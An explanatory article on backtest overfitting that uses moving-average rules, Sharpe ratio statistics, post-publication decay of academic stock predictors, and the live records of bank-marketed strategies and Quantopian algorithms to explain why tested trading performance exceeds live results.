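# Backtest overfitting and the gap between tested and live performance of trading strategies

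## What a backtest is and how a strategy gets from test to real money

A backtest simulates a trading strategy on historical data. A computer applies fixed buying and selling rules to past prices and adds up the profits and losses that an investor following those rules would have had. Investment firms use backtests to choose among strategies before they commit money, and sellers of funds and trading systems show backtests to customers. Strategies that people choose for their good backtest results usually earn less with real money than they did in the backtest, and some earn nothing.

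Anyone with a promising backtest therefore has to decide whether to fund the strategy, how much to expect from it, and what further test to require first. The answers depend heavily on how the backtest was produced.

### One rule from idea to live trading

One of the simplest trading strategies is to hold a share index whenever its price is above the average of its last 200 daily closing prices, and otherwise to hold cash. The idea is that rising markets tend to keep rising for a while, and falling markets to keep falling. In 1992 the economists Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron tested this rule and some similar ones on Dow Jones Industrial Average data from 1897 to 1986. According to *Market Timing Investment Methods on the Budapest Stock Exchange* (Nagy, 2024), they found that the rules had predictive power but that trading costs severely limited what anyone could earn from them.

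To backtest such a rule, a researcher has to settle details that the one-sentence version leaves out, such as the price and cost of each trade. Nagy tested rules of this type on the main Budapest share index. He computed the signals from closing prices but assumed that each trade took place at the next day's opening price, because by the time a closing price is known, it is too late to trade at it. He charged 0.3% for opening a position and another 0.3% for closing it.

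The choice of 200 days is also arbitrary. A researcher may try 150 or 250, or replace the daily price with a short average and buy when, say, the 5-day average rises above the 31-day average. Each variant tested on the data is a trial, even if it is never reported. Nagy ran 4,619 trials, combining short averages of 1 to 20 days with long averages of 20 to 250 days. In his version, the investor bets on a fall instead of holding cash when the short average drops below the long one.

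In-sample data are the data a researcher uses to design or choose a strategy. Nagy's in-sample period ran from 1998 to 2017. Over that period, the combination of 5 and 31 days scored best on his measure, the yearly return divided by the worst fall from a peak. It returned 13.4% a year after costs, against 8.2% for the index. Only about one variant in twenty matched the index.

Nagy had kept back the five years from 2018 to 2022 as a holdout, data set aside during the search and used only for the final test. Data that played no part in designing or choosing a strategy are called out-of-sample. On the holdout, the winning variant lost 7.9% a year while the index gained 2.1%. The likely explanation, according to Nagy, is backtest overfitting, which means choosing or tuning a strategy until it fits accidents of the past data that will not recur. He had also picked a more cautious variant, the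 combination of 7 and 110 days, because variants close to it had done well too. On the holdout it roughly matched the index's return, and its worst fall was less than half the index's. But it had made only 103 trades in 25 years, and a simulation with shuffled returns could not rule out chance at the strict 1% level he had set.

A strategy that survives its holdout often goes on to paper trading, in which the firm runs the fixed strategy on current market data with simulated orders. The strategy cannot have been tuned to these prices because they did not exist when it was fixed. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) praise two researchers, Leinweber and Sisk, who did something similar in public by presenting a strategy at a conference and announcing that they would publish its results on the next six months of data. Simulated orders do not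 show whether a real order would have found a buyer or seller at the assumed price.

Live trading comes last. Live performance means the results after someone has fixed the rules and either launched the strategy as a product or begun trading it with real money. A provider can launch an index that follows a trading rule before anyone invests in it, so the starting point of a live figure is worth checking.

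### The Sharpe ratio

Nagy's measure of return against worst fall is one way to rank strategies, but the usual one is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return minus the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns. The risk-free rate is what safe government debt pays, and the standard deviation measures how widely returns scatter around their average.

Suppose the 200-day rule returned 14%, −2%, 22%, 0% and 6% in five successive years, while government bills paid 2% each year. The returns above the risk-free rate are 12, −4, 20, −2 and 4 percentage points. They average 6 points and their standard deviation is 10 points, so the Sharpe ratio is 6 divided by 10, or 0.6.

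People usually state the Sharpe ratio per year. To calculate it from monthly returns, they commonly divide the monthly average by the monthly standard deviation and multiply by the square root of 12. This is correct if the monthly returns are independent of each other and come from the same distribution. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, warned against using this method as a general rule and made the more basic point that a Sharpe ratio is itself an estimate with a margin of error.

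A Sharpe ratio of 0.6 is about the same as that of the American stock market as a whole, which was 0.61 over 1,128 months (94 years) in a worked example from *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio*.

### Why short records say little

The margin of error is large. Statisticians often judge an average by its t-statistic, which counts how many standard errors separate it from zero. At a t-statistic of 2, a strategy with no real edge would produce a result that far from zero, in one direction or the other, only about one time in twenty. Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, give the link to the Sharpe ratio, and with yearly figures it comes to this:

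t-statistic ≈ Sharpe ratio × √(number of years)

The five years in the example give a t-statistic of 0.6 × √5, or about 1.3, well short of 2. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 needs a record of (2 ÷ 0.6)² years, or about eleven, before its expected t-statistic reaches 2. With a true ratio of 1.0 it needs four years, and with 0.3, forty-four. The American market reaches a t-statistic of 6 only because its record covers 94 years.

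Even after eleven years, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 will have a measured t-statistic below 2 about half the time. Over three years, it has roughly a 15% chance of earning less than government bills, and a worthless strategy has roughly the same chance of showing a ratio of 0.6 or better. A three-year record, live or simulated, is therefore often not enough to tell the two apart. Six months of paper trading provides even less evidence, since the expected t-statistic for the 0.6 strategy is only about 0.4. Paper trading can reveal a broken program or an absurd assumption about prices, but it can hardly confirm that the strategy makes money.

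The main attraction of a backtest is that it can give a researcher fifty years of simulated results within a day. That speed is also a problem, because it lets the researcher test thousands of variants of a strategy.

### Selection luck on random prices

The one-in-twenty figure applies to someone who tested a single strategy. Harvey and Liu calculate that if ten independent strategies have no edge, the chance that at least one passes the same test is about 40%. With thousands of variants, a good-looking result is close to certain, and the best score rises with the number of trials.

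*Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) presents an online tool the team built to let anyone watch backtest overfitting happen. The program first generates a random walk, a series of made-up daily prices in which each change is an independent random draw. Past prices carry no information about later changes, so no trading rule can have any skill on the series.

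The program then tunes a simple rule to the series. Once a month, on a fixed business day, the imaginary investor bets on a rise or a fall, and gets out after a set number of days or a set percentage loss. The standard setting has 22 possible entry days, 25 holding periods, 50 loss limits and two directions, which makes 55,000 variants. The program computes the Sharpe ratio of each variant, keeps the one with the highest ratio, and applies it to a new stretch of random prices.

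In the paper's example, the winning variant had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 on the data used to choose it and −0.18 on new data. Over 400 runs with different random numbers, the winners' in-sample ratios centred on 0.9 and their out-of-sample ratios on zero. On a ten-year backtest, the length used in half of those runs, a ratio of 0.9 corresponds to a t-statistic of about 2.8. An investor who saw the winner and did not know about the other 54,999 variants would have taken it for a solid finding. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) describes a later version of the tool that can run the same search on real closing prices of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

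A holdout catches the fluke in a single run, but not when people use it repeatedly. Bailey and colleagues point out that anyone who runs the tool often enough will find a variant that does well on both stretches of random prices. They also conclude that no minimum Sharpe ratio or fixed discount is safe. That seems right for an investor who doesn't know how many variants were tried before the one on offer. An investor with an honest count of trials can use it to make statistical corrections.

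The tool shows how convincing pure luck can look after a search of ordinary size, but not how many of the strategies offered in practice are products of luck. Real markets are not random walks by construction, and some strategies do have an edge.

### Four causes of the gap

Live results fall short of tested ones for four reasons: selection luck, faulty simulation, trading costs, and changing markets. The moving-average rules illustrate each.

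A **faulty simulation** contains trades that nobody could have made. The classic fault is look-ahead, which means using information that was not available on the simulated date. Suppose the index jumps 3% in a day and closes above its 200-day average. The signal to buy exists only after the close, but a badly written program may include that day's 3% in the strategy's return. Repeated over decades of data, this error can make a mediocre rule look remarkable. Kinlay's *Some Further Notes on Market Timing* describes an example. He had just written about a study by Glabadanidis with striking moving-average results when readers sent him a rebuttal by another researcher, Zakamulin, who traced the "too good to be true" performance to look-ahead. This kind of fault does not depend on luck and can distort a backtest even on the first trial.

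**Trading costs.** Over the full 25 years of Nagy's data, 45% of his variants beat the Budapest index before costs and 9% after costs. The combination of 5 and 31 days turned one unit of money into 39.8 units without costs and 8.1 with them, compared with 5.4 for the index. Zakamulin (2014), in *The real-life performance of market timing*, tested such rules out of sample with realistic costs and judged their reported performance to be highly overstated. LeCompte, in *Net Performance of SMA and Intrinsic Momentum Timing Strategies*, reports that in a 2013 draft of Zakamulin's paper the rules improved on the Sharpe ratio of the S&P 500 by only 7% to 12% between 1930 and 2012, which would raise a ratio of 0.6 by 0.04 to 0.07.

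**Markets that change.** A pattern may be real and then fade because the economy or market rules change, or because other investors discover it and compete the profit away. This looks the same as selection luck, because in both cases the strategy worked in the old data and fails in the new. Fang, Jacobsen and Qin (2014), in *Predictability of the simple technical trading rules*, used data from 1987 to 2011 to test the rules that had done best in Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron's 1992 paper. They found no evidence that the rules predicted anything. Fang and colleagues thought competition was an unlikely explanation, even though the 1992 paper was famous, and by Nagy's account they blamed overfitting in the earlier research.

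Bailey and colleagues tested 8,800 variants of a monthly trading rule on another random walk. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27 over about four years, and a standard test that did not adjust for the number of variants tried gave less than a 1% probability that its true ratio was below zero. A rule like that has no real pattern behind it, but when it disappoints, its promoters may say that other traders have found the pattern and competed the profit away. The difference matters to an investor because a research team that found a real pattern and lost it to competitors might find another, whereas a team that has been selecting noise will probably go on doing so.

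The causes also differ in how well an investor can check for them before funding a strategy. The investor can have the program checked for look-ahead, and small real trades will reveal much of the trading costs. The investor needs to know the number of trials and have some data that nobody has searched to judge selection luck. No test on past data can rule out a later change in the market.

Many investors skip these steps and simply set the expected live result below the backtested one by a flat discount. Harvey and Liu report that the customary discount is 50% of the Sharpe ratio, and they criticise it for treating strong and weak results alike. Even where halving is right, it quadruples the live record needed to confirm the result, for example from eleven years at a backtested ratio of 0.6 to forty-four at an expected 0.3. Few investors will wait that long, so most of the evidence has to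 be gathered before they invest.

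## What happened to published trading signals after publication

Academic finance has a large public record of how backtested strategies performed afterwards. Since the 1970s, researchers have published hundreds of company characteristics that predicted higher or lower share returns in past data. Each paper states which years of data it used, and the journal issue gives the publication date, so anyone with the data can rebuild the strategy and run it on the years that followed.

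Most of these strategies rank stocks by some characteristic, buy those at one end of the ranking and sell short those at the other. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. To test momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well, a researcher ranks American stocks by past return each month, buys the top fifth and sells short the bottom fifth. The return on this long-short portfolio is the return on the shares bought minus the return on the shares sold, so a rise or fall in the whole market largely cancels out. Other papers rank companies by size, by the ratio of accounting value to market value, or by one of many other items in their accounts. Finance researchers call the characteristic behind the ranking a predictor, a factor or an anomaly.

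### Returns before and after publication

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, rebuilt 97 predictors from 80 studies and split each predictor's history at the end of the original study's sample and again at that study's publication. On average, the original sample covered 27 years, the gap between its end and publication was nearly five years, and the period after publication was 13 years. The data ended in 2013.

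The end of the sample and the publication date help separate the causes of a decline. Selection luck ends with the sample, because a researcher cannot have picked a predictor for returns that had not happened yet. A predictor that worked only by luck would earn nothing after the sample ends, and publication would make no further difference. Competition from investors who learn about the predictor should appear mainly after publication. If the return compensates investors for bearing a risk, it should persist after both dates, because reading about it gives nobody a reason to trade differently.

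McLean and Pontiff did not deduct trading costs in any period. They also rebuilt every portfolio themselves, so their comparison leaves out most faults in the original simulations.

The average predictor returned 0.58% a month in the original samples. McLean and Pontiff estimate that it earned 0.15 percentage points a month less between the end of the sample and publication, and 0.34 points less after publication. These estimates, which give the commonly quoted declines of 26% and 58%, come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier record. The plain averages for the two later periods, 0.40% and 0.26% a month, give declines of 31% and 55%.

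McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit for selection luck, because some investors read the working paper before the journal published it and may have traded on it. The remaining 32 points are then a lower limit for the effect of publication. Neither limit is precise. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, put the standard error of the 26% at about 10 percentage points, because the gap between the dates is short, so luck could account for between none and 46% of the published returns. The estimates also changed considerably between drafts. In May 2013, using 82 predictors, McLean and Pontiff estimated the two declines at about 10% and 35%.

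Some of their other findings are hard to explain by luck. After publication, trading volume rose in the affected stocks, and short selling became more concentrated in the stocks the portfolios sold short. Each portfolio's returns began to move more closely with those of other published predictors and less closely with those of unpublished ones, as one would expect if the same funds had started to trade them all. Predictors that relied on thinly traded stocks, or on stocks with large price swings unrelated to the market, kept earning more than the rest. Such stocks are costly or risky for professionals to trade, which would have limited the competition.

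Trading also became cheaper over these decades, so the predictors might have weakened even if nobody had published them. To check this, McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor with the others in the same month, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all of them at once. The decline after publication was still 53%.

### Overfitting or competition

Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, studied which predictors' performance fell the most after publication. They rebuilt 72 predictors on American data from 1963 to 2014. To avoid look-ahead bias, they assumed that investors could not see a company's annual accounts until four months after its financial year ended. They dropped 12 predictors with in-sample Sharpe ratios below 0.3, and the remaining 60 averaged 1.15. After publication the ratios were 43% lower on average, and the median predictor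 kept 55% of its original ratio.

They then scored each predictor for signs of overfitting and for how easily competitors could trade it. The signs of overfitting included a short sample, a t-statistic below 3, a formula with more than two operations, and a Sharpe ratio that changed a lot when they left out some of the data. Predictors scored as easier to trade if they involved holding large, liquid stocks for a long time, because big funds can trade such stocks cheaply.

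The year of publication mattered most, explaining 30% of the differences in decay by itself. According to the line that Falck and colleagues fitted, a predictor published in 1990 kept all of its Sharpe ratio, one published in 2000 kept half, and one published in 2008, the latest year in their set, kept a tenth. Adding the overfitting score raised the explained share to 45%, and adding the competition score as well raised it only to 47%.

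These percentages describe how much each cause explains the differences in loss between predictors, not how much each contributed to the average loss of 43%. If competition had cut every predictor's Sharpe ratio by the same proportion, it would explain none of the differences but could still explain most of the loss. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) cites the study as showing that overfitting caused most of the decline, but these regressions cannot establish that.

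The year of publication also fits either explanation. Later researchers may have had to search harder because the obvious predictors were taken, and by then hedge funds had more money to trade quickly on new papers. The newest predictors also had only about six years of later data. By the rule of thumb linking the t-statistic to the Sharpe ratio, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio over six years is about 0.4, so the low end of the fitted line is uncertain.

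Investors can check several of the warning signs before funding a strategy. Predictors with at most two operations in their formula kept about 92% of their Sharpe ratio on average after publication, while more complex ones kept about 43%. However, only about fifteen of the 60 predictors were that simple, and complex formulas were more common in later papers. Sensitivity to a few observations also helped predict decay. Falck and colleagues tested each predictor a hundred times, removing a random tenth of the stocks each time, and those whose Sharpe ratio varied most across the runs decayed more after publication.

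A harsher test removed the most profitable 0.1% of positions. This lowered the in-sample Sharpe ratio by 5.4 on average, enough to make a typical predictor lose heavily. Removing only winners would hurt any strategy, but the predictors it hurt most were again the ones that later decayed most.

Timing gives another way to tell the two causes apart, but researchers disagree about how quickly performance fell. Falck and colleagues found that it began to weaken about a year and a half before publication, when early versions of the papers were circulating, and then fell very fast. They thought the fall was possibly too fast for competition to explain. Chen and Zimmermann studied 207 predictors and found a slow decline, with returns down by about 25% three years after the end of the original sample, 40% after five years and 50% after ten.

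Chen and Zimmermann attribute about 12 points of the 50% decline to selection and the other 38 to real changes in the market. They argue that luck cannot produce such a gradual decline, because one month's return on these portfolios barely predicts returns in later months, so a lucky streak should end within months of the sample's end. Each point on their chart averages three years of returns, which could make an abrupt drop look gradual for three years, but not for ten. Their argument is therefore the stronger of the two based on timing, at least for the later part of the decline, but it does not show how much of the early drop was luck.

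### How many signals were false from the start

Researchers also disagree about how many of the published predictors ever worked. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) collected 296 published factors that passed the usual significance test and applied stricter tests that account for the number of factors researchers have tried. They concluded that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false". Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) tested 452 anomalies and reported that 65% failed even the usual test, a t-statistic of 1.96.

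On the other side, Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, concluded that the majority of factors replicate and that they also work in a new data set covering 93 countries. The reported success rates could hardly be further apart:

| Study | Signals tested | What counted as success | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou, Xue and Zhang | 452 | t-statistic of at least 1.96, with little weight on very small companies | 35% |
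| Jensen and colleagues | 153 | support from a Bayesian model that assesses all factors together | 82% |
| Chen and Zimmermann | 207 | t-statistic of at least 2, using the original paper's method | 88% |

The 82% figure comes from Alpha Architect's *Factors are global respectable and repeatable*. In *Re-examining Equity Factor Research Replicability*, LeCompte gives 84.9% for the January 2021 draft and notes that the returns are before costs.

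Part of the disagreement is about which strategies had an original result to replicate. According to Chen and Zimmermann, the original papers had clearly shown statistical significance for only about 26% of the strategies that Hou, Xue and Zhang tested. Many of the others were variations on published variables, or variables that the original papers had never shown to produce a profitable long-short portfolio. The failure of such a strategy in the test does not contradict the original paper. When Chen and Zimmermann used the published methods and samples, their t-statistics closely matched the original ones on average.

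The treatment of very small companies also affects the failure rate. These made up 61% of the stocks in Hou, Xue and Zhang's data but only 3% of total market value. When Hou, Xue and Zhang gave small companies the same weight as large ones, as many of the original papers had done, the failure rate fell from 65% to 43%. An investor has reason to prefer the stricter version, because a return that exists mainly in companies worth 3% of the market may be real but of little use to a large fund.

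The third difference is the meaning of "false". The tests that Harvey, Liu and Zhu applied would reject between 80 and 158 of the 296 factors, depending on the method. The Bonferroni test, which rejects 158, limits the chance of even one worthless factor passing to at most 5%. A factor that fails such a strict test is unproven but may still have a real return. Chen (2022), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, simulated the statistical model that Harvey, Liu and Zhu had estimated and found that only about 9% of the simulated factors with a t-statistic above 2 had a true return of zero.

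Chen also gives a calculation that readers can check by hand. It starts from a mechanical search in which he and two colleagues built 29,000 strategies from accounting data, with no theory about which should work.

1. If none of the strategies worked, about 5% would have a t-statistic beyond 2 in either direction by chance. In fact 33% did, so at most 5 ÷ 33, or 15%, of those apparent successes can be flukes.
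2. This assumes that every strategy in the search could be worthless, which is too pessimistic. Worthless strategies would have t-statistics between −0.5 and 0.5 about 38% of the time, and only 21.5% of the strategies fell in that range. At most 21.5 ÷ 38, or 56%, can therefore be worthless.
3. Multiplying 15% by 56% lowers the limit on flukes to about 9%.

Chen applies this limit to published papers by assuming that researchers with theories find real effects at least as often as a blind search does. This assumption is plausible, although nobody can observe the predictors that researchers tried but did not publish.

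The result is weaker in the stocks that matter most to a large investor. When Chen weighted companies by market value, only 10.7% of the mechanical strategies had a t-statistic beyond 2, and the maximum share of findings that could be flukes rose to 41%. Chen also counts a finding as "true" if its average return before costs differed from zero over the period studied, however small the difference.

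### Why the pool matters

The same backtest result calls for a different discount depending on the pool of ideas that it came from. Chen and Zimmermann express this in a formula that shrinks a reported t-statistic towards zero:

expected true t-statistic = reported t-statistic × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + σ²))

Here σ (sigma) is the spread of the true strengths of the strategies in the pool around zero, measured in standard errors. If every strategy is worthless, as in Bailey and colleagues' searches on random prices, σ is zero and the formula shrinks any reported t-statistic to zero. If σ is 1, a reported t-statistic of 3 shrinks by half, to 1.5. For published stock predictors, Chen and Zimmermann estimate σ at about 3, which shrinks the same t-statistic by only 10%, to 2.7. They derive similar corrections, of about 13%, from the estimates of Jensen and colleagues and even from those of Harvey, Liu and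 Zhu.

In this model, the formula holds no matter how strictly journals select papers for high t-statistics. It assumes that true strengths follow a bell curve centred on zero, and it corrects only for luck, not for later competition or costs. The main practical difficulty is that an investor who sees a single strategy cannot estimate σ, although the team that ran the search can if it kept the results of all its trials.

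Results can look very different for predictors that forecast whether the whole stock market will beat safe government debt, rather than rank one stock against another. Chen and Zimmermann looked at 21 such predictors that had appeared to work in real time in the original papers. When Goyal, Welch and Zafirov rebuilt them, partly on longer samples, only 10 still pointed in the same direction. Six were significant at the 5% level and none at the 1% level. Chen and Zimmermann think luck could readily explain these findings, though they stress that the evidence is thin.

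The 200-day moving-average rule belongs with these market forecasts because investors use it to decide when to hold the whole index. The better record of the stock-ranking predictors is therefore only weak evidence in favor of such a rule.

### Using this evidence to judge a strategy

It is reasonable to start by assuming that a strategy resembling a published predictor will lose about half its return after publication. This is close to the customary 50% discount, but the published record suggests that competition usually caused more of the fall than selection luck did.

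For a private strategy, selection may explain more of the drop in performance than competition does. Falck and colleagues point out that competition should worry an investor less when the idea leaks out slowly. A firm can also test thousands of variants and show only the best one, with no referee to ask about the rest. Similarly, Liu separates the strategies that banks and asset managers sell from academic factors because the provider decides which ones to launch.

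Predictors with better backtests did not reliably keep more of their performance out of sample. McLean and Pontiff estimate that a predictor that returned 0.98% a month in its original sample lost about 37% of that return between the end of the sample and publication, compared with 26% for the average predictor. High returns may owe more to luck, and they also attract more competitors. Harvey and Liu argue for discounting statistically strong results less than weak ones, but Falck and colleagues found only slight support for this. Predictors with a t-statistic below 3 kept 44% of their Sharpe ratio and the others kept 59%, but with only 60 predictors, chance could easily produce that difference.

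These figures are all out-of-sample results, not live performance. Researchers calculated the returns afterwards for hypothetical portfolios. These portfolios would also have been awkward to run, because most of the original designs weight every stock equally, however small the company, and replace holdings every month. They assume that an investor can borrow any stock and sell it short at no cost.

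Chen and Zimmermann measured how more practical designs affect in-sample returns. Trading once a year lowered them by 25%, as did excluding the smallest companies. Weighting stocks by market value lowered them by about 35%. Falck and colleagues tested their predictors on an index of roughly the thousand largest American companies, over a recent period that came after publication for most of the predictors. The median predictor had only 17% of its original Sharpe ratio. Adjusting for the smaller number of stocks raises this to 37%, a fairer test of the original idea, but an investor limited to those stocks would have received the 17%.

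The average return in the original samples was 0.58% a month, or about 7% a year. The 58% decline after publication reduces that to about 3%, and if a more practical design lowers the return by another 30%, about 2% remains before the costs of trading and borrowing shares. According to Chen, a study he wrote with Velikov found that the published strategies have not been profitable in recent years once investors pay the spread between buying and selling prices.

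A fund would seldom trade one predictor alone, however. The average correlation between McLean and Pontiff's 97 portfolios was only 0.03, so their gains and losses largely offset one another, and a combination of many weak predictors can have a much higher Sharpe ratio than any one of them. Combining predictors smooths the returns without raising the average, so the combination is worth funding only if the predictors still earn something after costs.

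## How marketed strategies and platform algorithms did after launch

Banks, index companies and trading platforms offer strategies with a recorded launch date, or at least a date after which nobody changed the code. Compared with the returns of rebuilt academic portfolios, results from that date on are closer to what an investor who trusted the backtest would have received. However, most of these results are calculated index values, which usually leave out fees.

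### Strategies sold by investment banks

Investment banks sell "alternative beta" strategies, which follow fixed rules to earn a known type of return, such as momentum or carry (the extra income from holding assets with high yields). The strategies trade shares, bonds, currencies or commodities, and often sell short as well as buy. When a bank launches one, it gives investors a backtest covering the years before.

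Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017) started with about 3,000 such strategies and kept the 215 with enough data. According to Alpha Architect's 2016 article *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, these came from 17 banks and had on average 10.7 years of backtest and 4.6 years of live performance. The article adds that a bank typically cannot change the rules after launch, so the live results come from the same strategy that clients saw in the backtest.

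The median Sharpe ratio fell from 1.20 in the backtests to 0.31 after launch, and the median decline across strategies was 73%. Only 18 of the 215 strategies did as well live as in the backtest, and 65 had a negative live ratio. Lower returns caused the fall, not higher volatility. LeCompte reports in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* that the loss was at least 50% in every asset class and largest in currencies. The customary 50% discount would therefore have been too small for the typical strategy in this sample.

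The live records are short, so chance affected the individual results. Over 4.6 years, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 0.47. If every strategy had a true ratio of 1.20, about half would have beaten their backtests and very few would have had negative live ratios. If every strategy had a true ratio of 0.31, about 54 of the 215 would have had negative live ratios, not far from the 65 that did. The figures are compatible with a pool in which nearly every strategy had a weak edge, so a negative live ratio does not show that a strategy had no edge.

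The backtests must have looked convincing, since a Sharpe ratio of 1.20 over 10.7 years gives a t-statistic of about 3.9. In Chen and Zimmermann's shrinkage formula, luck alone could account for about three-quarters of that ratio only if σ, the spread of true strengths in the pool, were about 0.6, far below the 3 they estimate for published predictors. That 0.6 is likely too low, because luck was probably not the only cause of the decline; LeCompte notes that markets may also have adapted. But even a σ of 1 would justify halving the backtested ratio.

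Suhonen and colleagues also compared the last three years of each backtest with the first three live years. The median loss was 62%, and again 65 strategies had negative live ratios. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) presents this comparison as a way to exclude the market crash of 2008–2009, but the last three backtest years of a strategy launched in 2010 still include it.

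The most complex strategies, with many trading rules, filters and parameters, lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest ones. Falck and colleagues found a similar pattern in published predictors. Overfitting would produce this result, because each added parameter multiplies the number of variants a designer can try.

Some strategies also lost the exposure their names implied. A value strategy buys shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounts, so its returns should move with those of other cheap shares. The banks' equity value strategies showed this link in the backtests, but after launch it was negative and no longer statistically significant. Currency carry, bond and equity volatility strategies kept their exposures. Investors can check exposures early, because estimating what a strategy moves with takes a much shorter record of daily returns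 than estimating its average return.

Suhonen and colleagues suggested that banks show clients the returns a strategy would have earned with other parameter settings. They also noted that investors looking up a strategy on the Bloomberg data service often cannot tell where the backtest ends and the live record begins.

### Algorithms written on Quantopian

Quantopian was an online platform, now closed, where anyone could write and backtest trading algorithms in the hope that the company would fund them. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016), written entirely by Quantopian employees, studied 888 of these algorithms. The in-sample data ran from 2010 to the day the user deployed each algorithm, in the first half of 2015. The researchers then ran the unchanged code on data up to February 2016, which gave each algorithm at least six months of out-of-sample results.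 These results include estimated trading costs but are still simulations.

The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios. Algorithms with higher backtested annual returns did slightly worse afterwards. Risk was much easier to predict. LeCompte, in *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, reports that backtested volatility explained 67% of the variation in later volatility, and the worst backtested fall from a peak explained 34% of the variation in the worst later fall.

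The figure for the Sharpe ratio is low partly because the later period was short. Over six months, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even knowing every true ratio exactly would have explained only 11% of the variation in six-month results. With a standard deviation of 1, it would have explained a third. A good predictor would still have explained more than 2.5% in either case.

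Wiecki and colleagues found a better predictor by training machine-learning programs on many features of the backtests at once. The best program explained 17% of the variation among algorithms not used in its training. A portfolio of the ten algorithms it ranked highest had an out-of-sample Sharpe ratio of 1.8, compared with 0.7 for the ten with the highest backtested ratios. LeCompte cautions that trying several learning techniques on the same data and reporting the best one adds selection luck, and that the portfolio assumes daily rebalancing, which is costly. The test also covered so few months that the gap between the two ratios is smaller than the standard error of either.

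Quantopian could also see how much testing had gone into each algorithm, which outside investors almost never can. The more backtesting a user had done, the further the later results fell short of the backtest. This fits the results of Bailey and colleagues' searches on random prices, but it doesn't prove that the extra testing caused the shortfall, because users with weak ideas may also have kept testing for longer.

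In the forum discussion of the paper, a user named Grant described how he won Quantopian's first trading contest. He searched the web for lists of the best-performing stocks from the period the required backtest would cover, built his strategy from them, and tuned one parameter to reduce the backtest's largest drawdown. The strategy did very well during the one-month contest but failed afterwards. Choosing stocks this way is a form of look-ahead that checking the code would miss, because the code itself can be correct.

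Wiecki, replying to Grant, defended backtests as a way to check whether a strategy is built properly, for example whether it depends on the direction of the market or bets heavily on one industry. He thought unseen data was the best way to judge whether a strategy is worth funding. The results for the 888 algorithms support his view, since the backtests predicted risk well but returns hardly at all.

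### A larger sample of institutional strategies

Liu's April 2026 preprint covers 1,726 strategies that ten institutions marketed to large investors between 2009 and 2025. The average strategy had 13.7 years of backtest and 5.6 years of live performance, but Liu's main comparison uses only the last year before launch and the first year after.

Liu scaled all returns to a volatility of 10% a year. On this scale, the average return above the risk-free rate fell by about three-quarters, from 4.1% in the year before launch to 1.0% in the year after. The six-month comparison gives a smaller fall, from 3.6% to 1.5%. The 4.1% return corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.41, far below the median of 1.20 for the full backtests in Suhonen and colleagues' sample. Sellers show clients the full backtest, so the drop in performance that clients see after buying may be larger than the one Liu measured.

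Liu also found that strategies with one percentage point more return in the year before launch returned, on average, 0.137 points more in the year after. That is very little, but one year of returns at 10% volatility has a standard error of 10 points. If the true Sharpe ratios in the pool had a standard deviation of 0.5, the shrinkage formula would give a coefficient of only 0.2 even for genuine, unselected one-year records. The regression also controls for the earlier part of the backtest, so the 0.137 measures what the final year adds to the prediction, not how well the whole backtest predicts returns.

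A strategy can look good simply because its whole type had a good year. To allow for this, Liu sorted the strategies into seven groups, such as carry, momentum and value, and compared each strategy with the average daily return of the others in its group. In their first live year, 59% of strategies trailed their peers, and the median strategy trailed by 0.8 percentage points. After this adjustment, each extra percentage point of return before launch was associated with only 0.034 points more afterwards. Liu concludes that marketed backtests mostly reflect good conditions for a type of strategy, and little skill specific to the individual strategy.

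The two slopes are hard to compare, however, because by the paper's formulas the 0.137 refers to returns scaled to 10% volatility and the 0.034 to unscaled returns. The spread of first-year results drops from 11.7 points to 6.2 when Liu moves to the relative measure. The peer average explains only about 7% of a typical strategy's daily movements, so the change of scale probably accounts for most of that drop, and therefore for part of the drop in the slope. When Liu kept the scaled returns and added the return of a matching market index to the regression, the slope hardly changed. The lower slope is therefore weaker evidence for Liu's conclusion than it appears, though the conclusion may still be right.

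Liu then divided the strategies into fifths by how far their group's return in the year before launch exceeded its long-run average. Returns improved by about 0.8 points after launch in the fifth with the weakest preceding year, and fell by about 3.5 to 4.5 points in the two fifths with the strongest. Providers may find a momentum strategy easier to sell after a good year for momentum. Liu found no sign that providers also waited for a peak in a strategy's own record before launching it.

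Part of this pattern is automatic, because a good year for the group also raises the strategy's backtested return for that year. The strategy then has further to fall, even if it later earns as much as any other. The regression Liu offers as confirmation shows the opposite of the pattern. Liu defines the change as live return minus backtested return, so a positive coefficient means a smaller fall. For returns relative to peers, the coefficient on the group's prior strength is +0.716, which Liu reads as a larger fall.

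Liu also trained a model on earlier launches to predict which later ones would fail. Among strategies meant mainly to earn returns, the model was fairly good at identifying those that would fall furthest below their backtests. It was no better than chance at identifying those that would lose money, which matters more to someone deciding whether to fund a strategy.

Other researchers cannot easily check these results, because the data are proprietary and came from Liu's employer, the asset manager Resonanz Capital. Liu states that the firm has no financial interest in the strategies and took no part in the analysis.

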